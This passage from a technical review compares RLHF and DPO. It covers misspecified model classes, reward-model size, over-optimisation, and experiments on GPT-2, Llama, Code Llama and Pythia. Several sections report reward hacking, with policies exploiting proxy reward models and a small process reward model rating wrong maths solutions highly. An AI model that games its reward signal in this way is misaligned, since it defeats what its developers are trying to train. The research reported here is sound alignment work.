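If neither class contains its target and one class is larger than the other, either method can perform better. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, the true rewards are 1, 0 and 1 for short, medium and long answers, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the reward class contains a single function, which always scores longer answers higher. This function misranks short and medium answers and fits the comparisons worse than a constant score. RLHF still reaches a value of 0.729 with it, compared with 0.667 for DPO, because any move away from the reference reduces the share of medium answers.

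In another example from Shi and colleagues, DPO outperforms RLHF instead. RLHF has the larger reward class, but it learns rewards twice as large as the true ones and moves the policy too far from the reference, which they describe as overfitting. DPO's advantage is only about 0.0000045 on a value of about 0.89. The example proves that a strict gap is possible, but one this small would have no practical effect.

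Shi and colleagues conclude from these cases that, in general, the better reward model produces the better policy, because each method returns the best policy for its own reward model, explicit or implicit. The example with 0.729 shows that "better" cannot mean a closer fit to the comparisons. The paper's appendix derives a more useful criterion, that a reward model should match the true reward differences on answers its own optimal policy would generate. Ordinary training instead optimises accuracy on the answers in the dataset.

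A model class that can't quite represent its target may lose little performance. Shi and colleagues prove that DPO's value falls short of the optimum by no more than the largest error in any of its implicit reward differences. The same bound holds for RLHF, using its explicit rewards, if the policy class can represent every reward in the reward class.

### DPO as a projection

Gopalan and colleagues describe geometrically how DPO chooses its compromise. Treat the reward of each prompt–response pair as one coordinate, so that a whole reward function is a single point in a space with a huge number of dimensions. The implicit rewards that a policy class can express form a surface in this space, with at most as many dimensions as the policy has parameters. The true reward usually lies off the surface, and DPO picks a point on it:

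$$\hat r_{\text{DPO}} = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}(\Pi)} \sum_{x,y,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\; \mathrm{KL}\Big(\sigma\big(\Delta r^\star\big)\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(\Delta r\big)\Big).$$

Here $\mathcal{R}(\Pi)$ is the set of implicit rewards, $n_{x,y,y'}$ is the number of times the dataset compares $y$ with $y'$ for prompt $x$, and each KL term compares two probabilities of preferring $y$. If the true reward is in $\mathcal{R}(\Pi)$, DPO finds it regardless of the counts, as long as the comparisons cover enough pairs. Otherwise, the counts determine which errors matter most, so changing them can change the policy even with unlimited data.

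In the length example, the surface is the straight line of rewards of the form $(0, \beta\theta, 2\beta\theta)$. Suppose the true rewards are 0 for short, 1 for medium and −1 for long, with $\beta = 1$ and no limit on $\theta$. If the dataset compares only short with medium answers, the DPO optimum satisfies $\sigma(\theta) = \sigma(1)$, so $\theta = 1$. The policy then predicts those comparisons perfectly, but it has learned to favour longer answers and gives the long answer, the worst of the three, a probability of 0.67. Expected reward falls from 0 under the reference policy to −0.42.

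Other datasets give very different results:

| Training | $\theta$ | Probability of short, medium, long | Expected reward | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| DPO, short–medium pairs only | 1 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 | −0.42 | −0.687 |
| DPO, 98% short–medium, 1% of each other pair | 0.91 | 0.10, 0.26, 0.64 | −0.38 | −0.610 |
| DPO, all pairs equally often | −0.43 | 0.48, 0.31, 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.051 |
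| DPO, medium–long pairs only | −2 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.10 | −0.556 |
| Online DPO, true preferences | −0.29 | 0.43, 0.32, 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.054 |
| Optimising the true reward | −0.33 | 0.45, 0.32, 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.055 |

If short–medium pairs make up more than about 65% of the data and the other two pairs share the rest equally, DPO moves $\theta$ in the wrong direction. Optimising the true reward gives −0.33 regardless of the pair counts. An unrestricted policy could do far better than any policy in the table, with an expected reward of 0.58 and a value of 0.309.

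RLHF gets the result in the last row only if its reward model has learned the true reward. Short–medium pairs alone don't determine the long answer's reward, so no reward model could learn it from them. With the 98% mixture and unlimited data, a sufficiently expressive reward model learns all three rewards exactly, however rare the other pairs are. That mixture therefore isolates the effect of the policy class, while the dataset with only short–medium pairs also lacks comparisons involving the long answer.

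RLHF with the true reward never produces a policy with lower expected reward than the reference policy. RLHF maximises a policy's value, which is its expected reward minus a KL penalty. The penalty is zero for the reference policy, so its value equals its expected reward. The best policy in the class has at least that value, and its expected reward is at least as high because the penalty is never negative. DPO has no such guarantee when its policy class is misspecified.

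### Why the two methods choose different compromises

When $\beta$ is large, policies stay close to the reference and Gopalan and colleagues can solve for the RLHF policy approximately. For a policy with one parameter, their formula reduces to

$$\theta_{\text{RLHF}} \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(f, r^\star)}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{ref}}(f)},$$

where $f$ is the feature that $\theta$ multiplies (0, 1 or 2 for the three lengths) and the reference policy supplies the probabilities. Apart from the factor $1/\beta$, this is the slope of an ordinary regression line through the rewards. In the example it gives $-0.5/\beta$. At $\beta = 10$ the approximation is −0.05 and the exact answer is −0.048, but at $\beta = 1$ the exact answer is −0.33, so the approximation is poor there.

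RLHF and DPO both make a kind of projection, but RLHF weights responses by their probability under the reference policy, while DPO weights pairs by how often they appear in the dataset. If the dataset draws both responses independently from the reference policy and the rewards are small, the two weightings agree and the methods give nearly the same policy. For example, with rewards of 0, 0.1 and −0.1 and all three pairs equally common, both give a $\theta$ of about −0.05. The methods differ greatly only if the pairs are unrepresentative or the rewards are large enough for the sigmoid to flatten.

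Gopalan and colleagues' own example uses unrepresentative pairs. Their three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the policy's probabilities are in the ratio $e^\theta : e^{-\theta} : 1$. When 50 of 60 comparisons are between the responses worth 1 and 0, DPO gives $\theta = 0.40$. The best response falls from a probability of 0.33 to 0.21, below both of the others, and expected reward falls from 1 to 0.895. With ten comparisons of each pair, $\theta$ is −0.43 and expected reward rises to 1.17. Setting $\beta = 1$ in the projection formula reproduces both values of $\theta$. Even with balanced comparisons, DPO falls well short of exact optimisation of the true reward at that $\beta$, which would give $\theta \approx -1.0$ and an expected reward of about 1.42.

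In Shi and colleagues' example, two answers are equally good and DPO leaves the policy at the reference. Gopalan and colleagues call the reward in that example degenerate and symmetric, and their own example shows that DPO can also make a policy worse than its starting point. Their reference policy gives every response a probability of one third, so DPO's failure does not come from a reference that leaves some responses out.

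In the talk *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, Gopalan repeats the argument that real policy classes must be misspecified because language models have too few parameters. But an explicit reward model also has a finite number of parameters, so the same argument suggests that real reward classes don't contain their targets either. When both classes are misspecified, either method can perform better, and the theory alone does not determine which.

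### Freezing layers in GPT-2-large

Shi and colleagues tested the four cases on GPT-2-large, after the supervised fine-tuning on PKU-SafeRLHF described earlier. An existing harmlessness reward model, also based on GPT-2-large, served as the true reward. They trained on 10,000 prompts, evaluated on 2,000, and ran each experiment with three random seeds.

All of the strong policy's weights were trainable, and the strong reward model was the true reward. The weak versions were the partly frozen models mentioned earlier. Only the second half of the weak policy's blocks was trainable, while the weak reward model had only its head and last block trained, on the dataset's safety comparisons.

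| Reward model | Policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | RLHF gained a clear advantage as the rewards grew |
| Strong | Weak | RLHF did better |
| Weak | Strong | DPO did better |
| Weak | Weak | DPO did better |

Shi and colleagues multiplied the rewards by 0.4, 1 and 4 for the first row and by 1 for the other rows. The theory predicts equal performance at the optimum, but also that large rewards make online DPO's updates differ more from RLHF's, which fits the first row's result. They attribute the last result to a reward model that was too weak. Their discussion gives the direction of each difference but no effect sizes.

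The labels "RLHF" and "DPO" need some care here. The DPO in this experiment was online DPO. In place of PPO, the RLHF arm used a regression loss,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2 \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\big(\Delta r - \Delta \hat r\big)^2\Big],$$

which trains the policy's implicit reward differences to match those of the reward model. Both arms therefore sampled pairs from the current policy and compared the same implicit rewards with a target. This makes the experiment well controlled, because differences between PPO and supervised training cannot affect it. But it doesn't test the usual choice between offline DPO and PPO.

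The results with a weak reward model have another explanation. DPO used exact preference probabilities, computed from the true reward for every fresh pair, while RLHF had only a reward model trained on a fixed dataset. DPO therefore had better information as well as a less restricted source of rewards, and it might have done better even if every layer of the reward model had been trainable. A fairer test would have compared the restricted reward model with a full one trained on the same dataset.

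Freezing layers in the weak policy widened RLHF's lead over online DPO only if the lead is larger in the second row than in the first at the same reward multiplier. A lead in the second row is not enough, because RLHF can also beat online DPO with an unrestricted policy when rewards are large.

The experiment also did not establish that the weak model classes were unable to represent their targets. GPT-2-large has 36 blocks of about 20 million parameters each, so the weak policy still had about 350 million trainable parameters in its blocks, and the weak reward model had about 20 million. The results agree with the theory's predictions, but they come from one small model, one dataset and one judge of harmlessness. Shi and colleagues list the small scale as a limitation.

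Gopalan and colleagues varied a policy's capacity in finer steps but did not test RLHF. They trained the last 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the blocks in models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using 20 random seeds. They also tried training only the last block, or only rank-4 adapters inside it. Accuracy, measured by raw likelihood, generally rose as more of the model was trained, but improved little beyond 75%. Their modified version of DPO beat the ordinary version by a significant margin in the most restricted settings, as one would expect if misspecification were the problem. The experiment suggests that DPO benefits from a larger policy class, but it cannot show whether reward-model training would have benefited less.

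### Do larger studies isolate capacity?

Shi and colleagues also cite larger studies in support of their theory. One of these, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), compared PPO with DPO on dialogue and programming tasks, using models of 7 to 34 billion parameters. PPO did better on every task. Shi and colleagues interpret this as RLHF winning when the reward signal is perfect and the policy is restricted. However, the results they point to are from SafeRLHF, a dialogue dataset on which PPO used a learned reward model. Only the programming tasks had a nearly perfect reward, which came from running each program on test cases.

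The SafeRLHF results show how much DPO can change while the network stays the same size. All rows below use Llama 2 7B. Helpfulness is measured relative to Beaver, a model that the dataset's developers released.

| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO after general fine-tuning | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after further fine-tuning on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | +2.46 |
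| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO after general fine-tuning | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| PPO after further fine-tuning on safe responses | 99.6% | +4.47 |

In iterative DPO, the model writes new responses, a learned reward model labels them, and the latest policy becomes the next reference. Together, these changes raised the safety rate by more than 40 percentage points. Since Llama 2 7B could reach the higher rate, a lack of capacity alone cannot explain why the first DPO run was so unsafe. A misspecified policy class could still have contributed, since the projection account predicts this kind of sensitivity to the data. But noisy labels and poor coverage would also make DPO sensitive to the data, and the experiment does not separate these causes.

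PPO's results also depended heavily on its training settings. On the introductory problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, Code Llama 34B solved 38.6% after supervised fine-tuning, counting a problem as solved if any of five attempts passed. Basic PPO with a small batch size lowered this to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages (PPO's estimates of how much better an action is than expected), using larger batches and gradually updating the reference model raised the score to 44.4%. Iterative DPO scored 34.2%, which is better than basic PPO but worse than tuned PPO, with no change in either model's capacity.

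Xu and colleagues also ran APPS with three sizes of Code Llama. If iterative DPO lost mainly because its policy class was too small, one might expect the gap to shrink as the model grew. On the introductory problems it did not shrink consistently:

| Model size | Supervised fine-tuning | Iterative DPO | PPO | PPO's lead over iterative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% | 8.5 points |
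| 13 billion | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% | 3.4 points |
| 34 billion | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% | 10.2 points |

On the hardest problems, PPO's lead grew with model size, from 1.1 to 1.8 to 5.4 points. This is some evidence, though not strong, against a simple capacity explanation. A larger model also writes more correct programs to begin with, which gives PPO more successes to learn from. The training data also differed, since iterative DPO labelled five samples per problem from the base model and used a solution from the dataset if none was correct, while PPO kept sampling from its current policy for up to 16 epochs.

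DPO's worst result came on CodeContest, a harder set of programming problems. Code Llama 34B scored 15.2% after supervised fine-tuning, 22.4% after PPO and 0% after DPO, when it produced many meaningless snippets of code. The policy class contained a better policy, because training had started from one. A misspecified class can still lead DPO below its starting point, as the three-response example shows, but so can a dataset with no information about most possible programs.

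Xu and colleagues' theory concerns such gaps in the data. They prove that every policy PPO can reach also minimises the DPO loss, while DPO has additional solutions that favour responses outside the dataset. Their proof allows any policy, so the result does not depend on limited model capacity. However, the counterexample they use to separate the two methods has a reference policy that gives one response zero probability, which a real language model would not do.

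The choice of reference policy also matters in practice. With Code Llama 13B on APPS, replacing the pretrained reference with a fine-tuned one raised DPO's average score from 0.24% to 12.8% and PPO's from 13.8% to 15.1%.

Shi and colleagues cite the film-review experiment by Rafailov and colleagues as an example of the opposite case, in which DPO wins because the reward model is weak. They note that the experiment's reward model started from GPT-2-large and trained for only three epochs. But DPO also beat PPO when PPO received the true reward, so a weak reward model cannot be the whole explanation.

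## How small can a reward model be?

OpenAI used 6-billion-parameter reward models to train InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, with policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The reward model was about 3% of the size of the largest policy, but more than four times the size of the smallest.

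The choice of a 6-billion-parameter reward model was mostly practical. It saved a lot of computation, and training at 175 billion could be unstable, which was a particular problem because PPO's value model started as a copy of the reward model. The longer version of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* adds that 175-billion-parameter reward models might reach a lower validation loss, but that the 6-billion ones led to equally strong policies in preliminary experiments. It also reports that reward models overfitted quickly if they were trained on the same comparisons more than once, so the supply of comparisons was probably a tighter limit than model size.

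OpenAI therefore had some evidence that 6 billion parameters were enough for its purposes, but it did not look for the minimum. The ratio is also not typical. Swamy and colleagues observe that developers commonly use reward models at least as complex as the policy.

### Choosing the best of 25 summaries

Swamy and colleagues tested the effect of size directly, on the task of summarising Reddit posts. They trained explicit reward models from Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, then used each one for *best-of-N selection*, in which the policy generates N answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. This avoids the difficulties of reinforcement learning because the policy's weights never change.

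Swamy and colleagues tried N up to 25 with two policies, of 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-4o judged how often the chosen summary beat one written by a person. For the large policy, the smallest reward model did almost as well as the largest. For the small policy, a larger reward model brought no discernible improvement, but switching to the larger policy raised the win rate. They conclude that the reward can be approximated by a simpler function than the policy can. Shi and colleagues cite the result as evidence that policies need more scale to avoid misspecification.

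The evidence about policies is weaker than this suggests. The policies had been through supervised fine-tuning only, so none of them had learned from the comparisons. In the same paper, before any selection, the fine-tuned 1.4-billion-parameter model beat the human summaries 26.2% of the time and the 2.8-billion-parameter model 30.5%. The experiment shows that larger models write better, but it does not show how large a model DPO needs to fit preferences. Testing that would require repeating the selection with the implicit rewards of DPO models of each size.

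### Is the reward simple, or was the test too easy?

Three reward models can perform alike because the smallest has already learned everything relevant, or because the test cannot detect the differences between them. Several features of this test make the second explanation plausible.

One is that choosing among 25 answers is mild optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measure how far best-of-N moves a policy from its starting point with the formula

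$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

For N = 25 this is 2.26 nats (the unit of KL divergence when using natural logarithms). Their own experiments went up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

Mild selection also shrinks differences between reward models. Suppose that true quality and the reward model's score follow a joint normal distribution. Using a perfect reward model to choose from 25 answers would raise quality by 1.97 standard deviations on average. The gain would be 1.16 with a model that ranks 70% of pairs correctly and 1.25 with one that ranks 72% correctly. A difference of 0.09 standard deviations is easy to miss with three random seeds and a noisy judge.

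Disagreement among raters may also have kept the reward models close together. Ouyang and colleagues cite an agreement rate of about 73% between researchers in the project that produced the summarisation data. If two independent raters agree on 73% of pairs, the highest accuracy a model of any size can reach in predicting one rater's choices is between 73% and 84%, depending on how the disagreement is spread across pairs.

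The smallest reward model Swamy and colleagues tested had 1.4 billion parameters, which is not very small. Their result supports only the claim that, for choosing among a few summaries, a reward model of that size is about as useful as one five times larger.

### A few weights on a large backbone

In *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) froze Llama 3.2 1B and trained only a linear reward head on its 2,048 hidden features. They added a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes many weights to exactly zero. The table shows how many weights remained nonzero on two public preference datasets, rm-static and SHP.

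| Training pairs | Strength of penalty | Non-zero weights, rm-static | Non-zero weights, SHP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.018 | 4.5% (about 92) | 4.2% (about 86) |
| 3,200 | 0.009 | 7.5% (about 154) | 7.2% (about 147) |

Yao and colleagues report that the penalised heads ranked unseen pairs more accurately than unpenalised ones, by at least 3%. Shi and colleagues cite the range from 4.2% to 7.5% as evidence that real rewards are sparse, the assumption behind their theorem that DPO needs more data.

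However, the percentages depend on the penalty, so they do not measure the sparsity of human preferences. Yao and colleagues set the penalty to $0.5/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ pairs, so it halved when the data quadrupled, and more weights stayed non-zero. With all 76,300 pairs in rm-static, the percentage might be much higher. The gain in accuracy is also weak evidence of sparsity. By the counting argument given earlier, an unpenalised head with 2,048 weights can fit almost any labelling of 3,200 pairs, including its noise. Many kinds of penalty would reduce that overfitting, including ones that leave every weight non-zero.

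Sparsity also depends on the choice of coordinates. A linear head is a single direction in the hidden space. If the axes are rotated so that the first one points in that direction, the head has only one non-zero weight, yet each response's score is unchanged. Counting non-zero weights is therefore meaningful only while the backbone's features stay fixed. When Yao and colleagues trained the whole network and penalised only the head, accuracy rose by 0.9% for both Llama 3.2 1B and Pythia 70M.

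Shi and colleagues' theorem establishes a clear advantage for reward models over DPO only with a strict limit on the number of non-zero weights. Yao and colleagues strengthen this part of the case by proving that the practical, penalised estimator can achieve an error of the same order, $k \log d/n$, if the comparisons distinguish small groups of features well enough. This condition may fail in language models, whose hidden features are often strongly correlated.

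Even if 92 weights were enough, the reward model would not be small, because those weights act on features from a backbone with more than a billion frozen parameters. These features must capture whether an answer is accurate, polite or relevant before any head can reward it. Sparse heads suggest that reward training needs to change a good language model only slightly, but they don't show how small that language model could be.

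### Better data can matter more than size

Reward-model benchmarks give a rough idea of how much the backbone's size matters. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trained reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on the same 26 million curated comparisons. The scores below are averages over one set of its tests, and the first row is an older model from the same developers.

| Reward model | Parameters | Average score |
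|---|---|---|
| Older Skywork model, Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 58.7 |
| V2, Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 68.8 |
| V2, Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 72.1 |
| V2, Qwen3 | 4 billion | 74.9 |
| V2, Qwen3 | 8 billion | 76.2 |
| V2, Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 70.6 |
| V2, Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 75.3 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 82.5 |

Within the Qwen3 family, a model 13 times larger scores 7.4 points higher. The two Llama 3.1 models are the same size, but the newer one scores 23.8 points higher. The new data probably explains most of that gap, though other parts of the training may also have changed. The comparison also does not separate the effect of better data from that of more data. At 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 scores 6.3 points higher than Qwen3, so the backbone matters too.

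A good dataset can make a reward model with 0.6 billion parameters more accurate than an older one with 8 billion. But with the data held fixed, each increase in model size improved results in both families. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the reward is so simple that size stops mattering at one or two billion parameters.

Making a reward model larger can stop helping when data is limited. *SoliReward* (2025) trained reward models for generated video with 1, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and most of the improvement came between 1 and 8 billion. At 14 billion, the score margin between good and bad videos shrank on unfamiliar data, a possible sign of overfitting according to the paper.

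### Smaller reward models fail sooner under pressure

Training pushes a policy towards answers that the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. Guiding a policy is therefore harder than ranking a fixed set of pairs correctly. Gao and colleagues studied the harder task, using a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. Finally, they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

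The gold score rose at first and later fell, even though the policy was still improving by the proxy's measure. This is *over-optimisation*. For best-of-N selection, the gold score followed the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in DPO). The constant $\beta$ sets how quickly further optimisation does harm, and it fell smoothly as the proxy grew. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where it equals $\alpha^2/4\beta$. Halving $\beta$ with the same $\alpha$ therefore doubles the best achievable score and quadruples the KL divergence at which decline sets in. With PPO, $\log d$ replaces the second $d$ in the formula, and a single value of $\alpha$ fitted every size of proxy, so the whole effect of size was in $\beta$.

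This is compatible with the flat result on summarisation. According to the formula, a difference in $\beta$ changes the gold score by that difference times the KL divergence. If $\beta$ falls with the logarithm of model size, as Gao and colleagues found approximately, going from 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters changes $\beta$ by 23% as much as going from 3 million to 3 billion. The KL divergence at N = 25 is also 23% of that at N = 60,000. The effect of $\beta$ in the summarisation experiment would therefore be about 5% of the largest effect in Gao and colleagues' range. This calculation is rough because the two experiments used different models and tasks, but it shows why a clear effect of size appeared in one and not the other.

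Gao and colleagues also came close to finding a minimum size when they trained two reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters, both of which ranked pairs barely better than chance. But that minimum applies to imitating their gold model, a 6-billion-parameter network. A small model may be unable to represent that network's judgements, however simple human preferences are, and a large proxy may share the gold model's quirks. Experiments with a learned gold standard could therefore exaggerate the value of size.

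Harder tasks seem to need larger reward models. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) trained models to score each step of a mathematical solution and used them for best-of-N selection. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the 1-billion-parameter model showed severe reward hacking, giving high scores to wrong solutions. The 3-billion-parameter model did about as well as the 8-billion one.

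Validation loss is an unreliable guide to whether a small reward model is safe to optimise against. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that models with equal loss were equally robust, whatever their size. But *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that, among models of 44 million parameters, the one with the highest loss showed no over-optimisation, while some with lower losses did.

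Extra capacity cannot make up for missing comparisons either. With fewer than about 2,000 pairs, Gao and colleagues' reward models of every size stayed near chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a general limit. In their model, each answer's true reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the average gain from optimisation is at most roughly

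$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The size of the reward model does not appear, because the limit holds for any way of using the comparisons. The logarithm makes data a slow remedy: with $p = 1$, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the data limit by about 11%.

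The derivation assumes that the learner's only information about rewards comes from the comparisons, but a pretrained backbone already encodes a good deal about what people like. Even so, when Aouad and colleagues trained proxy models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model, a fitted curve of the formula's shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

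### Does a larger policy need a larger reward model?

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found a substantial benefit from reward models larger than the policy they train, which one might not expect if the reward is simpler than the policy. The reward models were judges that read two stories and named the better one, so they kept the language model's output layer instead of a scalar head. They labelled fresh pairs for online DPO, and a 32-billion-parameter gold judge, trained on Reddit votes, rated the resulting policies. The table gives Elo ratings, averaged over each run's five best checkpoints, for judges that answered without writing out their reasoning.

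| Judge | Policy | Gold Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 1467 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 1513 |
| 14 billion | 4 billion | 1630 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 1645 |

Replacing the 4-billion-parameter judge with the 14-billion-parameter one added 163 points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 72% of comparisons. Doubling the policy's size added 178 points. Across all their runs with this kind of judge, Raychev and colleagues fitted a gain of 176 points per doubling of policy size and 136 per doubling of judge size. Policy size mattered more in this fit, as it did for summarisation, but judge size also had a substantial effect.

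Part of the gain may come from stories that score higher with the gold judge without being better written. All the models belong to the Qwen3 family, and a judge with 14 billion parameters may resemble the 32-billion-parameter gold judge more closely than one with 4 billion does. In the run where the judge and the policy each had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories at the policy's highest-rated checkpoint had the same opening line.

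The study also found that the more accurate reward model did not always train the better policy. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold labels more often at every size, but they produced the worse policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. One partly trained judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of it with 82.3%. A developer therefore cannot tell from the Skywork scores which size to use for training a policy.

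Evidence is mixed on whether a larger policy needs a larger reward model. Gao and colleagues found that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold score at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy did not exploit the reward model sooner. Under Raychev and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion policy around step 320, while smaller policies were still near their best at the end, around step 460. These peaks are measured in steps rather than KL divergence, and a larger policy may move further in each step. With the judges that answered directly, larger policies did better throughout the range.

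Direct training benefits from size in a similar way. The overview *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a finding that a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimises less than a 1-billion-parameter model under DPO and related methods. With DPO, however, the extra size remains in the deployed policy, while a separate reward model is needed only during training.

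## Must a policy learn to generate good answers in order to rank them?

A policy can learn to rank answers correctly without learning to write good ones. Razin and colleagues prove this and trained a small model that did it. But developers use DPO to get a model that writes well, and Swamy and colleagues argue that DPO is at a disadvantage for this purpose whenever good answers are easier to recognise than to produce. Both groups call this difference in difficulty a *generation–verification gap*.

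Swamy and colleagues give the example of a maze. A reward model can learn from a few comparisons to prefer routes that reach the goal without crossing a wall. A policy has to know which way to turn at every point, so it needs comparisons from every part of the maze.

### A gain from the same comparisons

The argument grew out of an experiment on summarising Reddit posts. Swamy and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia models on human-written summaries, then used about 93,000 human comparisons to train one copy of each model by ordinary offline DPO and another as an explicit reward model. For online DPO, a policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. GPT-4o judged how often each final policy's summaries beat human-written ones.

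| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO, one pass | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Offline DPO, then online DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Starting from the fine-tuned model and training for the same number of steps, online DPO had a higher win rate than one pass of offline DPO, by 6.4 points for the 1.4B model and 5.9 for the 2.8B model. For the 1.4B model, a round of online DPO after offline DPO added 9.6 points, while a second pass over the human comparisons added 2.5. None of these runs used further human labels. The evaluation used 600 posts, so each run's win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, and the difference between the last two results for the 2.8B model is too small to interpret.

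Swamy and colleagues took some care to make the comparison fair. They tuned offline DPO until it scored well above previously published results. They also scored the policies without GPT-4o, using fit to the comparisons plus a KL penalty, and online training still did better.

They describe the training data as the only difference between the two methods, but their training details list two others. They sampled summaries at a temperature of 0.1, which multiplies the model's raw token scores by 10 before they are converted to probabilities, and the online DPO loss used the same multiplication. Online DPO therefore trained a sharpened version of the policy. The evaluation used a temperature of 0.01, at which a model nearly always picks its most probable token, so the summaries GPT-4o judged were closer to the sharpened version's output than to the unsharpened policy's.

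The other difference affects only the runs that began with offline DPO. Their online round used the DPO policy as its new reference, so the final policy could move further from the original model than two offline passes allowed. Updating the reference can itself affect performance. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that partly online DPO could beat fully online DPO when the reference was updated more often.

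### Searching only among policies for simple rewards

The equivalence theorems imply no gap when the reward and policy classes match, as they roughly did here. Swamy and colleagues explain the gap with a distinction from statistical learning theory. A *proper* learner chooses only from the class of functions that the target belongs to, while an *improper* learner chooses from a larger class. Suppose the true relationship between two quantities is a straight line and a learner sees ten noisy points. A proper learner fits a line, while an improper learner might fit a ninth-degree polynomial, which passes through all ten points and can swing wildly between them. Improper learning sometimes saves computation, but it can need much more data.

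On this account, human preferences follow a fairly simple reward function, and a reward model learns a simple function because large networks tend to do so. Reinforcement learning then finds the best policy for that function. Together, the two stages search only policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas DPO searches every policy the network can express, including many that fit the comparisons equally well but are optimal only for very complicated rewards.

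A theorem makes part of this precise. Let $\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}}$ be a set of simple rewards and $\Pi(\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}})$ the set of policies that are optimal for them. If the policy class contains the ideal policy for every one of these rewards, and the reference policy is left out for simplicity, RLHF with rewards from $\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}}$ has the same solutions as

$$\arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi(\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}})} \sum_i \log \sigma\big(\log \pi(y_w^i \mid x^i) - \log \pi(y_l^i \mid x^i)\big).$$

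RLHF is then the same as fitting a policy directly, but with fewer candidates. Swamy and colleagues see no obvious way to restrict a policy in this way except by learning a simple reward and then optimising it.

The theorem holds for any set of rewards, simple or not, so it doesn't show that human preferences are simple or that networks find simple rewards. Both claims need experimental evidence. For summarisation, the main evidence is the earlier result that small reward models chose summaries about as well as large ones.

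The hypothesis concerns how much data each method needs, so the gap should vanish with unlimited comparisons. Swamy and colleagues trained on progressively smaller fractions of the dataset and found that online DPO kept a roughly constant lead of 10 to 12 points. They suggest that even the full dataset is far too small to identify the best policy, and that the reward model may learn more complicated functions as data grows. This is possible, but if we accept this explanation, the hypothesis would have fitted a growing, constant or shrinking lead.

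### How well do the tests rule out other explanations?

Swamy and colleagues considered five other explanations and acknowledge that these are hard to rule out conclusively. They favour their own because they found the least evidence against it.

A rival explanation is that fresh samples from the policy are valuable in themselves. Swamy and colleagues reply that, by the data-processing inequality, sampling adds no information about the raters, and that one could in principle compute the best policy from a reward model without sampling from the policy. But when the policy class doesn't contain its target, fresh samples can still help even with unlimited data, as they did in the earlier example with rewards of 12, 0 and 24.

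One of their own experiments suggests the same thing, although they designed it to test whether reward models benefit more than policies from varied data. They replaced the human comparisons with pairs of summaries written by the fine-tuned 1.4B model and had GPT-4o choose the better summary in each pair.

| Training, Pythia 1.4B | Human comparisons | Model's own summaries, GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|
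| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 56.8% |
| Online DPO from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 58.8% |
| Offline DPO, then online DPO | 59.3% | 65.2% |

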